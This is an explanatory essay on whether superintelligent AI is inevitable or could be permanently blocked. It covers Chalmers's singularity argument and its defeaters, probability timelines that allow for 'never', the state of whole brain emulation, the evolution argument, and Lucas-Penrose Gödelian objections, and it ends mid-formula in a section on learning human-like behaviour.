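# Is superintelligent AI inevitable, or could a lasting barrier block it?

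## What "inevitable" and "barrier" mean here

Superintelligent AI is hypothetical AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly every mental task. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for expecting it. Designing machines is itself a mental task, so a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, called this the "singularity" in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Vinge and Kurzweil both presented the outcome as certain.

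Those who doubt that superintelligent AI is inevitable have different reasons. Some philosophers think no machine could be intelligent in the way a brain is. Some economists expect technical progress to slow as new ideas become harder to find. Others accept that such AI is possible but suspect that humanity will refuse to build it or will wreck itself first.

People who agree on nearly every fact can still disagree about whether superintelligence is "inevitable", because they mean different things by the word. They may also mean different kinds of machine by "superintelligence".

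### Names for advanced AI

Human-level AI means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task about as well as a human. Many authors call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a milestone used in surveys of experts, and its definition varies between surveys. One 2014 definition is an AI system that does at least as well as a typical person in most professions. This is less demanding than human-level AI, because a system that could replace most accountants, teachers and lawyers but couldn't do theoretical physics would still qualify as HLMI.

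Transformative AI is a matter of consequences. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test with three ways to pass:

- AI could do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists needed to develop a technology that drives such a transition.
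- AI could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

Superintelligence, in the definition of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

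One of Karnofsky's examples shows that AI could be transformative without being human-level. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, yet be unable to run a classroom or manage a building site. It would be transformative AI, but not human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. AI could also be human-level without being transformative. A whole brain emulation, which is a computer running a scanned brain's pattern of computation, would count as human-level AI, but if it cost a million dollars an hour to run, it would replace very few workers and might not transform anything. A forecast for one milestone therefore doesn't apply to the others, and a permanent barrier to superintelligence could still allow transformative AI.

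### Four claims inside "inevitable"

People who call superintelligence inevitable may be making any of these claims:

1. It is possible in principle: no law of nature or logic rules it out.
2. Someone will build it if the effort continues.
3. Nobody could prevent it.
4. It will come soon.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Some arrangement of matter might think far better than any person, but finding it might take more searching than humanity could ever do. Or the effort might be capable of succeeding, but governments might agree to end it and enforce that agreement. Or rivalry between states might rule out any such agreement, so that nobody could prevent superintelligence, but the work might take another three hundred years. A later claim can also be true while an earlier one is false, since superintelligence could be five years away and people could still be able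 to stop it.

Only the claim that superintelligence will come soon has really been tested so far. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. Neither prediction came true. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible, or even unstoppable, can accept that these predictions were wrong and predict a later date.

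Advocates differ in how many of these claims they make. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide them into a strong camp, which includes Vinge and Kurzweil, and a weak camp, which includes Bostrom. By 1993 Vinge had added human rivalry to his argument. He thought superintelligent machines would benefit their owners so much that people would do anything to build them first, which is a reason to think nobody could prevent them. Kurzweil went further. He described an exponential growth of order that began with the Big Bang, and called the singularity humanity's "destiny". Bostrom's argument requires that technological development continue and that superintelligence be feasible. He thinks both conditions are likely but neither is guaranteed. He is therefore making the claim about continued effort and adding that the effort will probably continue.

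Fisher and Severini are sceptical of the strong camp. They argue that if companies and governments believe AGI is coming regardless, each has a reason to race for it, and the race makes AGI harder to stop. If AGI ever does become inevitable, they say, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. People's beliefs partly determine whether they can prevent AGI, though not whether it is physically possible, so confident talk of inevitability is weak evidence that AGI was inevitable all along.

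### Barriers and delays

A lasting barrier is anything that keeps the chance of building superintelligence at or near zero indefinitely, whereas a delay only postpones when it is built. Four kinds of obstacle come up often, and each has a lasting version and a temporary one.

A limit in principle would be some fact about physics, mathematics or the mind that no engineer could get round. If thought depended on a non-physical process that nobody could copy or create, human-level AI might be permanently impossible. A limit on one technique would rule out only that technique. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computer can reproduce human thinking, which he attributes to special quantum processes in the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replies that people might then build an artificial system that uses the same processes. If Penrose were right, ordinary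 computers could not produce human-level AI and it would take longer to achieve, but it would not be ruled out.

Resources or ideas might also run out. Fisher and Severini describe a world of stagnation, in which bottlenecks multiply faster than the innovations that clear them. Whether stagnation is a barrier depends on how fast progress falls off. Suppose superintelligence takes three units of progress, and researchers make one unit in the first decade, half a unit in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, halving each decade. Their total approaches two but never reaches three, so stagnation is a barrier. If they instead make one unit, then a half, a third, a quarter, a fifth, and so on, the total grows without limit. It passes three in the eleventh decade, about eighty years later than it would at a steady one unit per decade, so stagnation is only a delay. Progress in the two cases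 is identical for the first twenty years.

A decision not to build would have to bind every group capable of building, and then their successors. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would stop anyone from going further. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, quotes Goertzel's two possible purposes for it: to hold off the singularity eternally, or to hold it off until humanity understands how to bring it about in a good way. Much the same machine would thus be a barrier or a delay depending on its instructions. (It could not be a barrier to human-level AI in either case, since it would already be more than that.)

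Lastly, civilization could collapse. If survivors of a nuclear war rebuilt in a thousand years, the war would count as a delay. Extinction would count as a barrier, and so would a collapse after which nobody ever rebuilt an industrial economy.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers's 2010 paper is the most careful statement of the case that superintelligence is on its way, and most of the later philosophical debate uses his terms. He works with a ladder of three rungs. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In outline, the argument runs:

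1. Before long there will be AI, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that we might be able to emulate a brain and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He supports the other two by arguing that most methods of making AI can be improved and by using a version of Good's reasoning.

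In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He chose the long window to make the premises easier to accept. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, he used the window again to answer the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate. Chalmers allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for any remaining internal structure, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. These estimates are, as he said, seat-of-the-pants, but they show that his argument has little to do with the claim that superintelligence will come soon.

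Chalmers also uses "defeater" more narrowly than the everyday word suggests. He means only something that stops intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their existing capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters are one class in a wider list of obstacles.

With a structural obstacle, the capacity for greater intelligence never existed or soon runs out. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, humans might be unable to make anything smarter than themselves, or each improvement might lead to a smaller one than the last. With a correlation obstacle, some ability, such as programming, would grow explosively without improving the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific problems. Manifestation obstacles are defeaters in the strict sense. Chalmers divides them into situational defeaters (disasters and resource shortages) and motivational ones,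 where people or machines don't want to continue or somebody actively prevents it. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to occur.

This list does not exactly match the four barriers. A collapse of civilization is a situational defeater, and a decision not to build is a motivational one. A limit in principle is not a defeater, because it would make one of the premises false. A shortage of resources is harder to classify. Chalmers says in a footnote that it could count either as a circumstance that keeps people from using their capacity or as proof that they never had it, and that the choice will not matter much for his purposes. It matters a good deal when asking whether superintelligence could be blocked forever, because if a permanent shortage of energy or money is a defeater, a person can accept every step of Chalmers's argument and still expect that nobody will ever build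 superintelligence.

### How much weight "absent defeaters" carries

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized this qualification on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), after hearing Chalmers give an early version of the argument in New York. Chalmers had apparently been asked what a defeater was and replied that it was more or less anything that humans or nature could put in the way. Pigliucci wrote that without a classification of defeaters, the argument comes down to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)."

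The paper that followed a year later contains the classification he found missing and answers the charge of triviality. In it, Chalmers says his conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater were simply anything that would prevent a singularity. Under the narrower definition, a person who accepts the conclusion can no longer say that machines will stall at the human level or that nobody will ever find the right method, and has to point to a disaster, a shortage or a choice as what would prevent a singularity.

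The objection holds only as a point about probability, since a conclusion that assumes no defeaters leaves open how likely defeaters are. Someone who is 90% sure of Chalmers's three premises, and who gives even odds that some defeater will occur, should put the chance of superintelligence within Chalmers's time frame at 45%. Those even odds come from a judgement about war, politics and human motives, which the three premises don't cover.

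In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) objects that Chalmers's argument proves both too much and too little. As a defeater, he argues that if superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they have probably arisen already and run simulated worlds, and humans probably live in one. The creators would then destroy humanity before it could produce a rival. Chalmers answers that most simulations would probably run with nobody watching and would pose little danger to their makers. Both the worry and the reply build one guess on another. Prinz also mentions plainer ways for humans to destroy themselves, such as disease, weapons and environmental ruin. Chalmers replies that he is happy enough with the limited conclusion that holds absent defeaters.

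That is a fair reply. His argument supports the claim that someone will build superintelligence if the effort continues and no catastrophe interrupts it, but not the claim that nobody could prevent it. Chalmers does not say that it supports the second claim.

### Timelines with room for "never"

Forecasters express their views as a timeline, a probability distribution over the date superintelligence arrives. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and some of that total may go to "never". The invented figures below are for three people who agree on when superintelligence will come if it comes at all (40% by 2050, 30% from 2051 to 2100, 30% after 2100) but disagree on whether it will come.

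| | By 2050 | 2051–2100 | After 2100 | Never | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | between 2051 and 2100 |
| Ben | 24% | 18% | 18% | 40% | after 2100 |
| Cleo | 16% | 12% | 12% | 60% | none |

Ben's numbers are Ana's multiplied by 0.6, and Cleo's are Ana's multiplied by 0.4. Ben and Ana agree about the pace of progress but disagree about the barriers. Ben still appears to expect slower progress, because his halfway year can fall several decades or more after Ana's. Cleo has no halfway year, so she would have to misreport her view if a survey required one.

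In such a table, a delay moves probability to later dates, while a lasting barrier moves it into "never". Two people may therefore both say "20% by 2050" even though one thinks the work is slow and the other thinks it would be quick but that something will probably stop it for good.

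## Why many think human-level AI can be built

People who put little or no probability on human-level AI never being built usually rely on three arguments. First, a brain is a physical system, so a machine that imitated one closely enough could do what a brain does. Second, evolution produced intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Third, researchers can try several routes to human-level AI, and all of them would have to fail for it never to arrive.

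### The emulation argument

Chalmers builds the argument from copying the brain on three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

A machine, in this sense, is a system of parts that interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be one, and Chalmers thinks the evidence so far suggests that the brain is too. He bases the second premise on the claim that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and on people's steadily growing understanding of biological systems. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that behaved much as a person does would count as intelligent whether or not it was conscious.

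Critics have attacked all three premises, and some claim to have proved that no computer could match the brain. Unless one of those proofs is correct, the weakest part of the argument is "before long". A computer that tracked every atom in a brain might be possible in principle but far too big for anyone to build. A practical emulation therefore needs a coarser description, perhaps of neurons and their connections, that leaves out most of the physics but keeps whatever makes the brain intelligent. The second premise depends on whether such a description exists and whether somebody can collect the data for it.

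### Where whole brain emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a brain emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none.

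To emulate a brain, researchers would need scans fine enough to capture the relevant structure, enough neuroscience to know which details matter, and enough computing power to run the emulation. The figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues, from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a member of the same team, and from SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*.

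| | Neurons | Recorded individually at the same time | Wiring mapped | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about half | all, in about ten datasets | basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | tens of thousands | all | whole brain, with some realistic responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 million | 1 mm³ of cortex (0.2% of the brain) | cortex with nearly 10 million neurons |
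| Human | about 86 billion | tiny regions, in clinical settings | 1 mm³ of cortex (0.00007% of the brain) | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

Computing power is the closest to being sufficient. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran the human model in the table on 14,000 graphics processors, taking ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Each model neuron had an average of about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator that works at the scale of 100 trillion connections, roughly twice the Fudan total. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed at which processors exchange data. One top-end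 chip can calculate fast enough to simulate a mouse brain made of simple neurons, but the model needs several times more memory than the chip has.

Scanning is much further behind. To map a brain's wiring, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with electron microscopes and trace every neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing and people correct its mistakes. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

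The price may well fall further. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press now estimates that the whole project would take about five years and cost $100 million. The savings come from a polymer that swells brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give neurons distinct colours, and an AI tracing tool from Google. That would be about $1.40 per neuron, or roughly $120 billion for a human brain if the cost per neuron stayed the same. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price, so these figures are projections from methods that work on small samples.

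A wiring map also doesn't show how the neurons behave. Researchers need recordings from a living brain for that, and no team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep this extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose studying worms, fish and flies until researchers can predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, then applying the same rules to larger brains, but nobody has those rules yet. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* (2026) describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which also concludes that measurement limits a digital brain more than computing does.

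The neuroscience is the hardest part to judge. Besides neurons and their connections, a faithful emulation might need to include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, or the many chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Nobody knows which of these matter, and a model that leaves out something important can still look convincing. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts neuroscientists' objections that Eon had combined existing models of the brain and the body, and that the result seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it was unclear how the brain was controlling the legs.

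*The digital sphinx* shows how easily this kind of demonstration can mislead. Researchers connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and got the fly to walk by training the software that linked the two. A roundworm has no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) avoids both problems by using a fly wiring map that includes the nerve cord, without training it.

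The term "digital twin" can be similarly confusing. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes it as an AI model that the team will train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging can't show single neurons, so by Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions the model would be a simulation.

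People who work on brain emulation are fairly optimistic about the long run. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) calls a coarse digital twin of the mouse brain feasible within five years and puts a functional human one twenty years away. The Asimov Press essay describes a human emulation as "likely in the next few decades". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so more money and staff could speed it up a lot. But researchers published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, and forty years later they still have no faithful emulation of its 302 neurons. That is a good reason to doubt that computing power is all that's missing, though it doesn't suggest emulation is impossible.

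### The evolution argument

Chalmers also argues from evolution. His first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical processes. His second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long. Evolution had no foresight and wasn't aiming at intelligence, so people who do aim at it should need far less time.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this. In one, engineers rerun evolution inside computers, with programs in place of animals. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to do this by brute force. They assumed that animals had about 10^25 living neurons between them at any time over a billion years of evolution, and that the simulation had to cover that whole period in one year. This would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed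 each model neuron was. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16, and they judged that even another century of growth at the usual rate would not close the gap. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that ran the mouse cortex in the table, performs over 4 × 10^17, but the lower estimate is still about 25 trillion times higher.

Engineers could skip much of evolution's work, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and the argument depends on the answer.

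The other version needs no such calculation. If evolution, a blind process, produced intelligence, then intelligence can't be very hard to produce, and clever engineers will probably manage it too. But people on any planet where intelligence evolved will see that evolution produced them, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. The observation is equally certain on both hypotheses, so it seems to give no reason to prefer either.

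Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is right. Under one rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, a person should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some relevant kind. All evolved observers find that evolution succeeded, so finding it yourself gives you no evidence. Another rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, adds that your own existence favours hypotheses with more observers in them. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Someone who knows only the setup and that they exist would think heads and tails equally likely under the first rule, but would think tails a hundred times as likely as heads under the second.

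The Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily, rather than being very hard to evolve, by about 10^1000. That would practically settle the matter. But anyone who accepts the assumption and sees even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like themselves exist would also have to be certain that they do. Shulman and Bostrom think some readers will reasonably want a rule that is more sensitive to evidence.

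Convergent evolution, where separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, offers such evidence. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not necessarily anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If evolving a brain as capable as a crow's from a worm's nerves took extraordinary luck, we would not expect it to have happened several times on one planet.

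Despite this evidence, human-level intelligence might still have taken rare luck to evolve. Nervous systems evolved only once, so the common ancestor might have had an extremely rare kind that was easy to improve. The step from crow-level to human-level intelligence might also be the hard one, since only one lineage has taken it. (Humans may have prevented others from taking it by wiping out their closest relatives.) Shulman lists both possibilities in a set of slides, along with the simpler explanation that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that nobody could scale up.

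The timing of evolution on Earth gives some evidence of how many very improbable steps it involved. Imagine that people have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and that you hear only about those who succeed. In the successful runs, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will take about equally long, and about as much time will tend to be left at the end. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left out of five or six billion, so evolution probably didn't go through many more than five or so very improbable steps. Even with seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Getting from an ape's brain to a person's probably took at most one such step, since humans and chimpanzees split only six million years ago.

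The physicist Brandon Carter drew the less encouraging conclusion from the same dates that intelligence normally takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that it evolved in time on Earth by luck. He reasoned that the normal time could be almost anything, so it would be a coincidence if it matched the lifetime of a habitable planet. If it were much shorter, humans would probably not have appeared so late.

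Shulman and Bostrom find strong support for the evolution argument under the Self-Indication Assumption and perhaps moderate support without it. Even then, the argument also assumes that engineers can solve the kinds of problem evolution solves, which biology can't show. Evolution is excellent evidence that matter can be arranged to think, but much weaker evidence that people will discover how to do it.

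### Gloor's case that every route would have to fail

Emulation has an advantage if intelligence is extremely hard to discover, because copying a brain doesn't require discovering how to design one. Lukas Gloor relies on this point in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016, last updated 2019), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing future suffering.

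Gloor argues that AI research could stall below the human level for a long time only if brains had a surprisingly efficient architecture that researchers couldn't match even with better hardware and many more years of work. Even then, as long as hardware kept improving, researchers could eventually copy the brain instead. He calls this approach, whole brain emulation, the "foolproof" route, and thinks its requirements might well be met before the end of this century.

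The owners of the first working brain emulation could copy it, run it faster than a living brain and reset it whenever it got tired. A hundred emulated copies of the best AI researchers might do years of work in weeks. If ordinary AI research had failed to reach superintelligence by then, the emulated researchers might close the remaining gap quickly, and superintelligence would arrive late but abruptly. This research matters because, as Chalmers points out, a more accurate emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent one, so emulation alone stops at the human level.

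Gloor concludes that, barring a collapse of society, anyone who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely ever to be built must be confident both that better AI designs will never be enough and that whole brain emulation will fail despite continued progress in hardware. He sees no good grounds for great confidence in either claim, "let alone both".

A person who is 90% sure that both routes will fail has to be at least 90% sure that each will fail, whether or not the two failures are connected, because two things can't both happen more often than either one does. For someone less pessimistic, the connection affects how small the chance of "never" becomes. The chance that both fail equals the chance that AI designs fail multiplied by the chance that emulation fails *given that designs have failed*.

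Suppose each route has a 20% chance of failing for good. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If a single cause always makes both fail together, the chance is 20%, and having a second route doesn't help. For a case in between, suppose there is a 10% chance of a problem that would defeat both routes, and that otherwise each fails independently about 11% of the time. Each route still has a 20% chance of failing overall, and the chance that both fail is about 11%.

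Designing AI and emulating a brain may not be fully independent routes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that emulation has different technical bottlenecks from deep learning, the method behind most current AI, so a slowdown in one might not carry over to the other. That is right if AI designs fail because nobody finds the correct algorithm. But emulation now depends on AI to trace neurons, so a stall in AI would hold it back. Both also need better chips and a lot of money. And if AI designs fail because neurons do something that standard computer models leave out, emulations built on those models will fail for the same reason. In that case, the second 20% chance of failure might be closer to 100%.

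Chalmers counts machine learning, direct programming and artificial evolution as further routes to human-level AI, and he acknowledged in 2010 that every route had proved surprisingly hard. Repeated disappointment across different methods gives some reason to suspect that the problem itself is harder than people thought. The record has improved since then. Gloor cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level in under 24 hours each, given only the rules.

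### Vinding's replies

Magnus Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* answers Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph, and some of his replies are about wording. He says surveys that define human-level AI by "most human professions" are vague, because professions change as machines take over parts of them. He also thinks the term "superintelligence" is confused. If it means something that achieves goals better than any single expert, the economy as a whole already qualifies. His complaint about loose usage is fair, but it doesn't defeat Gloor's argument if the word means one artificial system that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

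Vinding denies that emulation is foolproof, and he is right, since it has not yet worked even on a worm. He notes that many people doubt that one scan could capture a brain's changing activity, that a digital computer could reproduce the brain's physical complexity, or that such a computer could solve the binding problem, the question of how separate processes in the brain combine into a single experience. He adds that many enthusiasts hope emulation will save them from death, which may bias them towards believing in it. The worry about a single scan is well founded, and it is why Zanichelli and colleagues also want recordings from living brains. The binding problem would block human-level AI only if intelligent behaviour required a unified experience, which nobody has shown.

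He also disputes that evolution was blind. Our ancestors chose their mates partly for their mental abilities, so intelligence helped select for intelligence for a very long time. This weakens the contrast between mindless evolution and clever engineers. But it doesn't make the process impossible to imitate, since a programmer could let simulated creatures choose their mates too.

Vinding argues against a sudden leap because emulated researchers could not make miners dig or ships sail much faster, and better hardware depends on both. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who expects an economy of emulations to double many times before it produces software better than the emulations. These points concern only the speed of later progress, since human-level AI would already exist if there were emulated researchers.

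As evidence that AI had stalled in important ways, he listed things computers still couldn't do, such as holding a meaningful conversation and learning from a few examples. Language models have since made conversation a poor example, which counts in favour of Gloor's view that better designs might be enough.

Vinding's most serious reply is about hardware, because Gloor's case assumes that it keeps improving. Vinding wrote that silicon transistors would have to stop shrinking within about a decade and that other kinds of hardware progress were slowing as well. He also thought software gains would be less likely while hardware grew slowly. A hardware stall is the clearest example of a single cause that could stop both routes. How much a stall would matter depends on how detailed an emulation has to be. If simple model neurons are enough, the largest supercomputers are already near the necessary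 scale, and a stall would come too late to rule emulation out. If every neuron needs a detailed chemical model, the computing power needed could rise by a factor of thousands or more, and emulation might never be practical.

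## Arguments that human-level AI cannot be built

Several authors claim to have proved that people can't build human-level AI. Their arguments challenge the case for it, which treats the brain as a machine that people could copy or match. One argument starts from a theorem in logic, another from the difficulty of learning from examples, and a third from the limits of mathematical models.

A proof that human-level AI cannot be built must contain a mistake if the same reasoning would also rule out human brains, which exist, or something computers already do.

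### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms plus mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of a moderate amount of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. For any such system S, he constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in S". If S proved the sentence, S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

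The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his reasoning and the long dispute that followed. In outline:

1. A computer that produces truths of arithmetic has definite starting assumptions and a definite set of operations, so it is equivalent to some formal system.
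2. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the computer can never produce.
3. A human can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
4. So the human mind is not that computer.

A programmer could add a machine's unprovable Gödel sentence as a new axiom, but the result would be a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Lucas therefore presented his argument as a method for refuting any claim that a particular machine is a model of the mind.

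Most critics attack the third step. Gödel showed only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence. Suppose someone tells Lucas that he is system S. To see that S's Gödel sentence is true, he has to know that S, which is his own reasoning, is consistent. But Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If Lucas were such a system, he could prove, as the computer can, that "if S is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true", but he could not prove that S is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before the 1961 paper came out.

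Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake and correct themselves when they notice. He argued that an inconsistent machine would accept both halves of a contradiction without correcting itself, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it might then accept any statement. But a machine could use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement, or its contradiction might be so hard to reach that it never drew any conclusions from it. Lucas also suggested that people must assume their own consistency to think at all, but even if they must, the assumption could be false.

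The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a separate problem in 1967. Writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires a thorough understanding of the system, and the system that describes a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. A person could then be a consistent machine and never find the sentence they couldn't prove. C. Whiteley gave a simpler reply, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, while Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but this hardly shows that he is a different kind of thing from everyone else.

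Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* has a more elaborate version, which uses soundness in place of consistency. A sound reasoner proves only true statements. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that she is sound, so she knows that F is sound. Adding the assumption that she is F gives a system F′, which she knows is also sound. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But on the assumption that she is F, she is also F′, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. This contradiction means that no formal system captures all her reasoning.

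Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is the claim that a mathematician knows she is sound. Mathematicians make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody refuted it until 1890. Penrose answers that such errors are correctable, and that his argument depends only on statements mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague. If "unassailable" means that a belief will never turn out to be false, then unassailable beliefs are sound by definition, but nobody can be sure which of their beliefs qualify.

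Gödel's own conclusion was weaker than Lucas's or Penrose's. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

Even if the argument were sound, it would not rule out human-level AI. Lucas himself said it shows that a mind is better than a given machine in one respect, not in general. A computer that couldn't recognise its own Gödel sentence as true might still design microchips, run companies and do almost all of mathematics better than people, which would make it superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defends the related claim that no machine will ever compute a function that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot. This limit would put machines at a disadvantage only if people could compute such functions, and nobody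 has shown that they can.

The argument applies only to computers, so it does not rule out brains. Penrose locates the brain's quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein structures inside cells. His critic S. A. Klein doubts that quantum effects have much influence on neurons, because the brain is warm and its proteins vibrate in so many ways. Even if Penrose is right, his argument rules out only ordinary computers.

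### Learning to behave like a human

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that thinking is a form of computation, which Lucas and Penrose deny, and therefore that some program behaves as people do. It argues that nobody can find that program in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* zeros and ones, with something a human might do in that situation. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like behaviours in situation *s*. Given a limit K on the program's length, she has to find a program A for which

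Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

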